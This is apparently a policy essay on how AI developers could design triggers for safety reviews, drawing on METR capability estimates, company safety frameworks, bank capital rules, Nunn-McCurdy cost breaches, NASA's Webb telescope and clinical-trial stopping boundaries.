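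When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans will focus on stronger safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

Raising the alert threshold is reasonable if Google set it too low. Google may also change its alerts or test more often when progress speeds up. But the framework does not require a waiting period, a published reason or an outsider's agreement before Google changes an alert. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, adds that the framework does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. A team under deadline could therefore respond to an alert by raising its threshold,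 and people outside Google might not know.

Anthropic relies more on elapsed time. Its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Just before a new report appears, the information in the previous one may be seven months old. At METR's latest growth rate, time horizons would have grown almost fourfold in that time.

Off-cycle updates fill part of the gap. If Anthropic releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has publicly analysed, it publishes an analysis with the release. If the model is used only internally, Anthropic has 30 days to publish, and the duty covers only risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of earlier models. The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model fits this description, not when staff start using it, so a slow determination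 delays the update without breaking the rule. Counting from the first day of internal use would prevent this delay but lead to some unnecessary reports.

### Capability

Capability is the measure closest to the danger, which is why safety frameworks rely on it. But nobody can test a model's capability until the model exists, and by then the developer has already paid for the training and promised the product to someone.

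Capability measurements can also be very noisy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and estimated a time horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 13 times the bottom, a gap of more than a year of progress at the current pace. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could set an upper bound on its ability. METR has since added harder tasks, but the problem will return whenever models catch up with the tests.

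Noise can make it unclear whether a trigger has been met, as with Anthropic's threshold for automated research. One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the rate of AI progress, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the critical value of 2. The estimate also depends on which models are included, and had been about 1.7 without the unreleased ones, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

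Well-informed people therefore read the evidence differently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had not taken part in the project, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a separate review of Anthropic's August report, METR calculated that the company's private figures implied a factor of 1.97 and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. But according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against that conclusion.

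On November 10, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The company explained that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators", and acknowledged that it had in the past recognised an acceleration only after the fact. The rule was sensible to let expectations count. If it had required an observed doubling, with the whole interval above 2, Anthropic could have waited through several more models before declaring the threshold met.

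A developer should therefore decide in advance which part of the interval triggers the rule. A rule that fires when the upper end reaches 2 would already have fired, but the lower end is still below 2. The upper end is a suitable trigger for a review, because a false alarm does little harm. A stop needs stronger evidence, though not necessarily the near-certainty that comes from requiring the lower end to reach 2.

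Developers can also get a low capability score without obvious cheating, by leaving out their newest internal models or testing a model without the techniques that bring out its best work. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it considered the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. An outside evaluator with access to the model could repeat a sample of the tests with more effort and see how much the scores rise.

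### Defining a capability overrun

A capability overrun is measured against the developer's forecast, unlike a capability threshold, which is an absolute level. The developer therefore has to write the forecast down before training starts. It picks a test close to the risk it worries about and states a range that it expects to contain the model's score with, say, 80 percent probability. The model overruns if it scores above that range.

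If the forecasts are well calibrated, the developer knows the false-alarm rate of such a trigger in advance. With an 80 percent band and equal chances of missing on either side, about one model in ten should land above the band. If three in ten do, the forecasters are consistently underestimating.

Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a measured time horizon of 12 hours. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, had come out two months earlier with a time horizon of about 6 hours. METR's published estimates at the time allowed for a doubling time of seven months, or possibly as little as three. Over two months, that gives a band from 6 × 2^(2/7) = 7.3 hours to 6 × 2^(2/3) = 9.5 hours. A rule based on the best estimate of 12 hours would have started a review because 12 is above the band, but a rule based on the lower end of the interval, 5 hours, would not. A real band should be wider, because this example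 treats two companies' models as one series and ignores measurement error in the starting figure.

A developer could game this trigger by making the band so wide that no model could leave it. A good rule would require the developer to have safeguards ready for the top of the band before training ends. The developer would then have a reason to forecast honestly, because widening the band would cost money and narrowing it would make a review more likely.

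Someone outside the company also needs to hold the forecast, or staff could write it after seeing the result. Outside readers can't check the forecasts behind Anthropic's November declaration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Zinner notes that the redactions covered forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason, that the details could help other developers speed up, is a fair argument for giving forecasts confidentially to an evaluator and publishing only whether the model fell within the band.

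Forecasts of dangerous abilities will often be poor. Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on a safety buffer of 6x in effective compute between a tested model and the next threshold. A year later, the company replaced the figure with informal estimates because its techniques could not support confident predictions. A forecast band allows for more error, since a developer can make it wide where it knows little. But a model can perform exactly as its developer expected and still be dangerous, so the developer also needs an absolute threshold.

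### Money, and the 20 percent pledge

Spending gives the earliest warning, since a budget can show that a much larger model is coming before anyone has designed it. Accountants already track spending against plan, and US defence and space programmes use percentage cost growth to trigger reviews.

Spending is a weak measure of danger. It may jump because customers are using existing models more or because chips have become expensive, and it may stay flat while better algorithms make the next model far more capable. Companies can also move costs between accounts or let a partner buy the hardware. Triggers based on spending, or on a team's share of compute, are better suited to protecting resources promised to safety work.

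OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and pledged the team 20 percent of the compute the company had "secured to date", over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 as its two leaders left. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received close to the promised amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Fortune relied on unnamed sources, but one of the departing leaders, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

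The pledge's wording allowed several readings, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI was on course to break it. According to Fortune's sources, staff never learned whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year for four years, or very little at first and most of it at the end.

"Secured to date" also fixed the amount of compute, so OpenAI could have kept its commitment while safety research's share shrank as the company grew. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year in 2023 and tripled its capacity every year, it would have 2,700 units in the fourth year. A team that received 20 units every year would go from 20 percent of the total to 0.7 percent. On the 5 percent reading, it would end with 0.2 percent.

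A measurable version of the pledge would have to settle several things:

- The unit should be chip-hours, weighted by how powerful the chips are, because prices change.
- The share should be a share of all compute used in the same quarter, not of a stock fixed on one date.
- A written list should define which projects count as safety work, with a rule for research that also improves the product.
- Each quarter should have its own minimum, so that managers can't postpone the whole amount to the final year.
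- Someone outside the team's chain of command should keep the log and publish the share.

The log should also record requests that managers refuse. Refusals begin in the first weeks of a quarter, whereas a shortfall in the quarterly share shows only after the quarter ends. A trigger could call for a review once managers have refused, say, 25% of the chip-hours that the safety team requested in any month. The team might respond by asking for more than it needs, so the reviewer would have to look at what the requests were for.

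### A late indicator in bank regulation

American bank regulators have decades of experience with numerical triggers, and their main difficulty has been that the measure moves too late. In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent institutions stay open, which made the eventual losses larger. Congress responded in 1991 with Prompt Corrective Action, a set of rules that require regulators to act as a bank's capital falls. Capital is what would remain if the bank paid all its debts, so it absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the government's deposit insurance fund.

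The table shows two of the ratios the rules use. One compares total capital with risk-weighted assets, and the other, the leverage ratio, compares core capital with unweighted assets. A bank that falls short on either drops to the lower category.

| Category | Total capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio, % | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10 or more | 5 or more | None |
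| Adequately capitalized | 8 or more | 4 or more | Needs a waiver to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Under 8 | Under 4 | Must submit a plan to restore capital; faces limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 6 | Under 3 | Regulators must impose stronger measures, such as a forced sale of shares or new management |
| Critically undercapitalized | A separate test: tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | Regulators must generally take the bank over within 90 days |

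The design has much to recommend it, because the consequences grow in steps, the first ones are mild enough to impose early, and the last leaves regulators little room to wait. Yet the rules did not prevent heavy losses during the financial crisis. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that failures since 2008 had cost the insurance fund nearly $60 billion. Every bank that went through the process because of low capital and then failed caused a loss to the fund. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never gone through it.

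The comparison is limited evidence, because the banks that went through the process may have differed from the others, and banks that raised capital to avoid it do not appear among the failures. But GAO convincingly explained the poor result. Capital falls only after a bank records its losses, and a bank may take a long time to record losses on bad property loans. Other signs of trouble appeared sooner, including weak earnings, deteriorating loans, unstable funding and heavy lending to a single sector. Regulators often saw such problems early but were inconsistent about when they took enforcement action. GAO recommended that they consider adding other measures to the capital triggers.

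Tested capability has much the same weakness as bank capital. It is the quantity that matters most, but the recorded figure changes only when someone updates it, and that person may have reasons to wait. A similar remedy for an AI developer is to use the early, unreliable measures for mild responses and save the severe ones for strong evidence. A doubling of effective compute could start a short check. A forecast that the next model might reach a threshold could require the security work to begin, since that takes longest. Measured capability could then block the release. A calendar limit would still be worth having as a backstop, in case all the other measures track the wrong things.

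## Setting levels and baselines: cost and schedule breaches in US defence and space programmes

Setting a trigger such as "15 percent over plan" requires choosing how much growth to allow and which plan to measure it against. AI developers have little experience with either choice. The US Congress has been adjusting both for more than forty years, mainly through the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982, which covers the Pentagon's largest weapons programmes. Congress later gave NASA a similar rule.

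Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy proposed the act after large overruns on prominent weapons, including the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile, according to *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2016). McCurdy assumed that the prospect of a hostile reaction would force senior officials to ask whether a programme was worth its new price. Senator John Tower, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, compared the reports to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks".

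### Two unit costs and four limits

The act applies to major defence acquisition programmes. In 2020 dollars, a programme qualifies if it will spend more than about $3.1 billion on procurement or $525 million on research and development, as the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) explains. Each programme office tracks two figures:

- The program acquisition unit cost is the total cost of development, procurement and construction, divided by the number of units.
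- The procurement unit cost is the cost of procurement alone, divided by the number of units.

Suppose a programme plans to spend $6 billion developing an aircraft and $4 billion buying 100 of them. The acquisition unit cost is $100 million and the procurement unit cost is $40 million. If production costs $1 billion more than planned, the acquisition unit cost rises by only 10 percent, but the procurement unit cost rises by 25 percent. If development costs $2 billion more instead, the acquisition unit cost rises by 20 percent and the procurement unit cost doesn't change. Tracking only one of these figures would therefore miss one of the overruns.

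The U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions* sets the limits and requires officials to remove inflation before calculating any increase. A breach occurs when either unit cost reaches any of these limits.

| Type of breach | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% or more | 30% or more |
| Critical | 25% or more | 50% or more |

Unit cost can also rise without mismanagement. The Pentagon planned to buy 24,000 Small Diameter Bombs, then decided it needed only 12,600. The price of each bomb fell slightly, from $24,000 to $23,000, but the fixed costs were spread over about half as many bombs. The acquisition unit cost therefore rose by 17 percent, which was a significant breach.

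Congress later wrote an exception for such cases. A programme with a critical breach can keep its existing approval if, without the change in quantity, its unit cost would have grown by no more than 5 percent over the current baseline, or 10 percent over the original. Officials must state in writing that rising costs, delays or technical problems did not cause the change in quantity. Without that condition, officials could cut a troubled programme's order and blame the overrun on the smaller order.

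### Why one baseline is not enough

The original baseline is the cost estimate in the first approved plan. Officials usually prepare this plan before Milestone B, the decision that lets a programme begin engineering and manufacturing development. The current baseline is the estimate in the latest revision of the plan. Officials may revise the plan at later milestones, after a breach or a fully funded restructuring, or when the programme has changed so much that the old plan is impractical.

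Until 2006, the act used only the current baseline. Programmes could avoid reporting a breach by re-baselining shortly before they reached 15 percent, as a Department of Defense explanation of the change acknowledges. Suppose a unit cost starts at 100 and officials adopt a new baseline after every increase:

| Unit cost | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline | Result with both baselines |
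|---|---|---|---|
| 114 | 14.0% | 14% | No breach |
| 131 | 14.9% | 31% | Significant breach |
| 150 | 14.5% | 50% | Critical breach |

Under the old rule, this programme's cost would have risen by 50 percent without triggering a report. Five successive increases of just under 15 percent would have roughly doubled it.

Congress added the original baseline in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2006, which became law on January 6, 2006. Eleven programmes that had not been in breach immediately moved into the significant category, although only the comparison had changed. This is good evidence that the gap had mattered in practice.

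The current baseline is still useful, because it catches a sudden jump early. If its limit is *c* and the limit on the original baseline is *o*, the original baseline becomes the tighter constraint once revisions have raised the plan by more than

(1 + *o*) / (1 + *c*) − 1

The limits on the current and original baselines coincide when the current baseline is about 13 percent above the original for a significant breach (1.30 / 1.15 − 1), and 20 percent above it for a critical breach. A programme that has revised its plan once, by 5 percent, will therefore reach the limit on its current baseline first, while one that keeps revising upward will eventually reach the limit on the original first.

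Officials can replace the original baseline only after a critical breach, so a programme must first go through the full review. In the example, 150 could become the new original baseline, and the next critical breach would come at 187.5. Six of the 31 programmes on the Pentagon's list for 2007 to 2015 breached twice, bringing the total to 37 breaches.

When Congress wrote a similar rule for intelligence systems, it measured the 15 percent limit against the current baseline only, as the definitions in the U.S. Code show. An intelligence programme could therefore in principle still go from 100 to 150 as the table describes.

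### From a breach to a decision

Programme managers submit a unit cost report to their service's acquisition executive within 30 days of the end of each quarter. If they have reasonable cause to suspect a breach between these reports, they must report it immediately. The executive decides whether a breach has occurred. If it has, Congress must be notified within 45 days of the end of the quarter or of the manager's mid-quarter report.

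The Pentagon also sends Congress a Selected Acquisition Report, its standard account of a programme's cost, schedule and performance. After a breach, the report must give the reasons for the increase, name the officers responsible for controlling costs, and describe what they are doing about it. If the breach is only significant, the process ends there.

Congress enforces the reporting and certification requirements by blocking new funds. The U.S. Code's *Breach of significant cost growth threshold or critical cost growth threshold* bars the Pentagon from committing new funds to a programme's major contracts if the required report is missing or, after a critical breach, if the Secretary of Defense has not certified the programme. The block continues after the documents arrive, until Congress has had them for 30 days of continuous session.

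After a critical breach, the Secretary must find the root cause of the cost growth. With the Pentagon's director of cost assessment, the Secretary must also estimate the cost of finishing the programme as planned, of finishing it with reasonable changes, and of buying an alternative, and must assess whether other programmes will have to lose money to pay for it. The Secretary must then terminate the programme or certify five things to Congress, as the U.S. Code sets out:

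- The programme is essential to national security.
- No cheaper alternative would meet the military requirement.
- The director of cost assessment considers the new cost estimates reasonable.
- The programme matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it.
- Its management is adequate to control costs.

The deadline is 60 days after the Selected Acquisition Report is due. Congress introduced this presumption of termination in 2009 because it was concerned that the Pentagon was keeping programmes with chronic overruns and not explaining why their costs had grown.

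If a programme is allowed to continue, the Pentagon must withdraw its latest milestone approval and restructure it to address the root cause of the breach. The Pentagon generally can't sign new contracts or extend old ones until the programme is approved again, although the official in charge of milestones can permit enough contracting to carry out the restructuring without wasting resources.

The process has slowed as Congress has added to it. In 1983, the Secretary's certification could come at most 97 days after the end of the quarter with a critical breach. By 2016 the limit was 195 days, or 225 if the report coincided with the president's budget. Certification could come as late as 285 days after a manager first had reason to suspect the breach.

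The Pentagon also has its own, earlier warning. A programme's plan typically sets cost limits 10 percent above its targets, and a manager who expects to exceed one must immediately report this to the official in charge of milestones. Within 90 days, the programme must be back within its limits, have a new baseline, or have been reviewed. The early warning is sensible, but the option of a new baseline allows the re-baselining that Congress had to guard against in 2006.

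### The record

Critical breaches were more common than significant ones between 2007 and 2015, and most came in the first four years.

| Period | Critical | Significant | Breaches per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2010 | 15 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 2011–2015 | 9 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Total | 24 | 13 | 4.1 |

The rate then stayed low. The Congressional Research Service reports 12 critical and 12 significant breaches over the ten years from 2012, which is also 2.4 a year. That count overlaps with the table, so adding the totals would count some breaches twice.

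Three of the 24 critical breaches led to termination. The Army's Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter ended in 2008, before Congress introduced the presumption of termination. The VH-71 presidential helicopter and the Joint Tactical Radio System's Ground Mobile Radios (a set of vehicle radios) ended afterwards. The presumption evidently did not make termination common, because a Secretary who wants to keep a programme can usually certify it.

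The Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, cites four terminations among 37 programmes in its *Fact Sheet* (2025). The fourth seems to be the Navy Area Defense programme, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2001, before the period covered. The group's conclusion that a breach rarely ends a programme is still fair. It calls the law a "box-checking exercise" and argues that Congress learns about overruns too late and that the Secretary has too much freedom to recertify programmes. It proposes requiring explicit congressional approval for any programme to continue after a critical breach, or after a certain number of them.

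Good evidence supports the complaint about lateness. Most cost growth in weapons programmes has historically occurred during engineering and manufacturing development, yet 20 of the 37 breaches came later, in production. Some of these resulted from smaller orders. Others occurred because costs had built up for years before the total crossed a limit, and by then the Pentagon had already spent the development money.

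The limits also miss some cost growth. The first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had each grown by more than 22 percent in procurement cost by 2016, but the limits applied to the class as a whole, which had not breached them. The limits exclude the cost of operating and maintaining a weapon, which analysts put at two-thirds or more of its lifetime cost. A manager can therefore look better under the act by choosing a design that is cheaper to buy but expensive to maintain.

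Defenders of the act point to the information it produces. Congress learns the cause of a breach and gets a new estimate and a list of alternatives, even for programmes that officials might prefer not to discuss. It is harder to show that the act deters breaches. Breaches did become less frequent, but few analysts credit the act, and tighter budgets, better cost estimates and fewer new programmes could also explain the decline.

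Managers do at least change their behaviour to avoid a breach. The manager of the Marine Corps' AH-1Z attack helicopter programme reportedly said that it had cut a planned purchase from 105 aircraft to 58 "to avoid a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach". Cutting an order usually raises unit cost, as it did for the bombs, so the cut would prevent a breach only if the dropped aircraft were unusually expensive. The success is ambiguous, because the threat of a report influenced the programme but Congress may have missed out on the report itself.

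A breach can also be due more to an unrealistic baseline than to poor management. Pentagon officials and outside analysts have long blamed overruns on estimates that were far too low when programmes began. A low estimate helps to win approval, and the breach may not come for five or ten years, when other people are in charge. A 2017 RAND study of Air Force programmes with extreme cost growth found that the Pentagon had typically approved Milestone B too early. In these cases a stricter limit would expose the problem sooner, but preventing it would require a better estimate.

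### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the Air Force's planned replacement for the Minuteman III, a nuclear missile that has been in service for about 50 years. The programme includes the missile, built by Northrop Grumman, and the replacement of more than 600 facilities across five states. It received Milestone B approval in 2020. In January 2024, the Air Force told Congress that the unit cost had risen by at least 37 percent, which was a critical breach.

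The review found a much larger overrun, and by July 2024 the Pentagon put the programme's cost growth at 81 percent. The estimate is now at least $141 billion, which implies a starting figure of about $78 billion. The Pentagon still certified the programme in July 2024, but it withdrew the Milestone B approval and ordered a restructuring.

Sentinel's certification makes the presumption of termination look weak, and the Project On Government Oversight cites the programme as an example of the law's weakness. But the restructuring addressed a serious mistake, the Air Force's plan to convert the existing Minuteman silos. In a notice of October 9, 2026, the Air Force said that key milestones "were no longer achievable" because of the cost and schedule risks of conversion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos*. It now intends to build new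 silos and has to prepare another environmental study, which it expects to finish in spring 2028.

Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'* also reports less dramatic changes. Senior officers met to settle how large the launch control complexes needed to be, and the Air Force set up a separate construction organisation with the Army Corps of Engineers. The Government Accountability Office said the breach had given the Air Force an opportunity to correct earlier mistakes, but warned that the software design and delivery schedule remained unfinished, according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026). The Air Force might have found the silo problem without a breach, but the breach forced it to reconsider the plan before most of the construction had been done.

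The programme still has no new Milestone B approval. The Pentagon was expected to decide in December 2026, nearly three years after the breach. In September, General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said, "I don't think we're anywhere near a number right now" (Military Times, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*, 2026). The withdrawal of Milestone B also removed the associated baselines, so there has been no settled figure for measuring any further growth.

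The critical breach led to a long review, but the programme continued during it. Northrop Grumman assembled a full-size inert missile on a test pad in California, and the Air Force opened a building there for preparing test missiles. In February the first flight was due in March 2028, about four years late, but the Air Force later brought it forward to June 2027. On December 2, Northrop Grumman said that the Air Force had approved flight testing in 2027, according to the Russian news agency Interfax's *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel*.

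### Changes to the law since 2024

Congress has kept the percentages and the presumption of termination. PolicyRisk's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold*, an April 2026 edition of the law, still contains the presumption. The U.S. Code's *Breach of critical cost growth threshold*, which contains the rules for programmes that are not terminated, had no amendments after 2021 when the publisher last checked on September 1, 2026.

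The main changes concern which programmes the rules cover. In December 2024, Congress told the Pentagon to apply the same limits and critical-breach procedures to highly sensitive classified programmes, which had been exempt. The defence act of December 2025, however, raised several dollar thresholds, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) expected to leave fewer programmes subject to stringent requirements. McCarter & English's *FY2026 NDAA* reports that the threshold for a "major system" rose from $540 million to $1.3 billion in total spending. Nunn-McCurdy uses a different category, so this change would not by itself exempt a programme from Nunn-McCurdy.

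The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 could still change the rules. In July, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) surveyed the House and Senate versions and listed no amendment to Nunn-McCurdy, though the House version would adjust some acquisition thresholds. Lawmakers were still discussing the final bill's contents in late November, according to Defense Daily's *Components' Test Site for LGM-35A Sentinel Finishes Construction at Vandenberg*.

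### NASA's rule and the Webb telescope

The NASA Authorization Act of 2005 set a rule with a stricter final consequence for NASA projects with a lifetime cost above $250 million. If a project's development cost is likely to exceed its baseline by 15 percent, or a key milestone is likely to slip by six months, NASA must report to Congress and analyse the alternatives. If development cost will grow by more than 30 percent, and Congress does not pass a law to continue the project within 18 months of that report, NASA can then spend money on it only to close it down.

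This is close to what the Project On Government Oversight wants for the Pentagon. The head of NASA cannot let a project continue just by signing a certificate. But the requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, because an ordinary appropriation for the project counts as permission to continue.

The James Webb Space Telescope went through this process. In its 2009 baseline, NASA planned to launch it in June 2014 at a lifetime cost of about $5.0 billion, of which $2.6 billion was for development. In 2010 an independent panel found that the project was well over budget and blamed budgeting and management, not the technology. NASA produced a new plan in 2011, with a launch in October 2018 and a lifetime cost of $8.8 billion. The development cost had grown to $6.2 billion, about 140 percent over the baseline.

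In July 2011, the House committee responsible for NASA's budget proposed cancelling the James Webb Space Telescope. That November, Congress funded the telescope but capped its cost before operations at $8 billion. NASA could not change this cap by adopting a new plan.

In 2018, after further technical problems, NASA moved the launch of the James Webb Space Telescope to March 2021 and raised its lifetime cost to about $9.7 billion. That was nearly double the 2009 plan but only about 9 percent above the 2011 one, so comparing total cost with the latest plan would have made the overrun look minor. But the launch had slipped by 29 months, far beyond the six-month limit, and the project was going to exceed its cost cap. NASA had to return to Congress, which raised the cap to $8.8 billion in February 2019. The telescope launched in December 2021 and has worked very well.

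Congress therefore had two occasions to end the project and continued it both times. Given the telescope's scientific results, those look like good decisions, although the money came at the expense of other missions. The case also supports a schedule trigger alongside a cost trigger. Nunn-McCurdy has no schedule breach, though a six-month delay to a major milestone requires the Pentagon to send Congress an extra report.

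### What an AI developer could borrow

The two-baseline design suits AI developers because their commitments can also weaken a little at a time. Suppose a developer promises eight weeks of outside testing, but each launch plan after the first allows 10 percent less than the one before. The first five plans would allow 8, 7.2, 6.5, 5.8 and 5.2 weeks. A trigger set at 15 percent below the previous plan would never fire, but a second trigger set at 30 percent below the original eight weeks would start a reassessment at the fifth launch.

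Capability can creep in the same way. METR recently estimated that the time horizon of AI models doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer that released a model every two months would increase the time horizon by a factor of about 1.47 each time. If it ran its full set of tests only when a model's time horizon was at least 1.5 times the previous model's, it could skip them indefinitely. The fixed baseline should therefore be the last model that went through the full tests.

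The Pentagon's percentages would not work for AI capability. At the same rate of progress, a time horizon grows by 15 percent in about three weeks, so a 15 percent limit would be triggered at almost every release. A developer would need to base its levels on its forecasts and on how much extra capability its safeguards can handle.

It would also need a rule for replacing the original baseline. Congress allows this only through a full review after a critical breach. That is a good rule, but the Sentinel case suggests that the old baseline should also remain in force until the new one is ready. A trigger that applies only to "major" models gives a developer a reason to call its next release a minor update, and one that uses an average across a model family could miss a large change in a single model, as the act did with the carriers.

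Other features depend on conditions that AI developers don't have. Accountants can count dollars and aircraft, so most disputes about unit cost concern forecasts and the reasons for an increase. The risk from a model has no equally settled unit. Congress also controls the money and sits outside the programme, whereas a developer's executives would have much less reason to refuse themselves permission.

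The Pentagon's deadlines are also far too long for AI developers. Deciding what to do about a critical breach can take more than six months, so a developer that copied the timetable would still be reviewing one model after releasing several successors.

These rules protect budgets, and a budget trigger can work against safety. The Pentagon has defended the time it takes to declare a breach partly on the grounds that senior officials can use it to cut costs or reduce the programme's scope. A team training an AI model could respond to a spending limit by shortening its tests, since that saves money without making the product look worse. A developer that adopts a spending trigger should therefore exclude safety work from the total and treat any cut to planned testing as a separate breach.

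## Deciding who responds and what happens by default

The Nunn-McCurdy rules specify who must report a weapons programme's breach of a limit, who must review it and by when. If the Secretary of Defense does not certify the programme, the default is to terminate it. AI developers have written much more about what should trigger a response than about who carries it out. If nobody has agreed on the response before a trigger fires, people will improvise one under pressure, which the trigger was meant to prevent.

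### The parts of a response

Take the trigger that fires when a launch plan leaves fewer than six weeks for outside testing. A complete response could look like this:

| Part | Example | Likely result if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who is told | The head of safety, one board member and the outside testers, all on the same day | The launch team chooses who hears about it |
| Who decides | A named executive who does not set launch dates, with a named deputy | Each manager assumes that another is handling it |
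| What is frozen | The public release and any announcement of its date | The model is out before the review ends |
| How long the decision may take | Ten working days | The review drifts until the launch settles the matter |
| What follows if nobody decides | The release stays frozen and the board takes over | Silence counts as permission |

The freeze is the hardest part to get right. If the review takes ten days and the launch is eight days away, the review is pointless without a freeze. But freezing everything would leave thousands of expensive chips idle and stop the testing that the reviewers need. A sensible freeze covers only the steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights. A developer can still withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, though with some embarrassment. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety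 and Security Bill*, a committee of British MPs heard that some models cannot reliably be recalled once they have been widely copied.

### Continue unless stopped, or stop unless approved

The default action is what happens if the responsible person does not decide in time. The launch goes ahead if the default is "continue unless stopped" and waits if it is "stop unless approved".

In the earlier false-alarm example, a simple comparison of the two possible mistakes seems to favor continuing by default. Letting a flagged launch go ahead causes about 15 units of harm on average, while stopping it for a week causes 50.

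However, the default also affects how often the deadline passes without a decision. Under "continue unless stopped", a launch team gains if the reviewers are slow, so it has little reason to hand over its test results promptly. Under "stop unless approved", the same team will press the reviewers for a decision. Suppose, using invented percentages, that reviewers miss the deadline for 30 percent of alarms under the first default and 5 percent under the second. The expected harm from missed deadlines is then 0.30 × 15 = 4.5 units per alarm if launches continue, and 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 if they stop. Stopping can therefore be the better default even when each individual stop does more harm than good.

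"Stop unless approved" lets a reviewer block a launch by doing nothing, without giving a reason. The deputy and the board in the table are there to prevent that. A developer can also use both defaults at once, letting training and internal testing continue while holding the public release until it is approved.

OpenAI has moved toward requiring approval earlier in a model's development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which is a complete, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation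 or nuclear power.

### Independent monitors in clinical trials

The executives who could stop a launch usually want it to happen. Clinical trials involve the same conflict of interest. A drug company that sponsors a trial hopes for a good result, and the doctors running it may have spent years on the treatment. Many large trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the outcome. At planned points during the trial, a statistician independent of the sponsor shows the committee how patients in each treatment group are doing. The committee then recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial.

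The sponsor normally doesn't see these comparisons until the end. Early results are unreliable, and knowing them could spoil the rest of the trial. Doctors might refuse to leave patients on the old drug if the new one seemed to be ahead, and the sponsor might switch to a different measure of success if it seemed to be behind. Not seeing the results also protects the sponsor's reputation, because it can change the plan for practical reasons and nobody can accuse it of reacting to the numbers.

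An AI developer can't copy this completely, since its engineers need test results to fix the model. It could still send the results to the decider before the people who set the launch date see them, and it could choose the test and the pass mark before anyone runs the test.

### Stopping boundaries

A committee that checks the results repeatedly needs a strict rule for stopping, because each check is another chance to mistake random variation for a real effect. Statisticians conventionally call a difference significant if its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, is no more than 5 percent. If a treatment has no effect, a single test at this level gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time.

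Now suppose the committee looks at the data five times, at equal intervals, and stops the trial as soon as the p-value falls below 5 percent. If the five results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

The results at different looks aren't independent, because each look includes all the patients from earlier looks. The correlation between the results at look *j* and a later look *k* is √(*j*/*k*), so the fourth and fifth looks nearly always agree. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe allowed for this overlap in 1969 and found that five looks give a false-alarm rate of about 14 percent, nearly three times the intended rate.

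Statisticians correct the problem by requiring stronger evidence at the early looks, using a set of limits called a stopping boundary. The Haybittle-Peto boundary, from the 1970s, has the advantage of being easy to remember. It uses one strict limit for every look before the last, commonly a p-value of 0.1 percent, and leaves the final test at about 5 percent. Four early looks can then add at most 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 percentage points to the false-alarm rate.

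O'Brien and Fleming proposed a boundary in 1979 that starts out extremely strict and relaxes as data accumulate. It uses the z-score, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). With *K* planned looks, the trial crosses the boundary at look *k* if the z-score, ignoring its sign, is at least

*c* × √(*K*/*k*)

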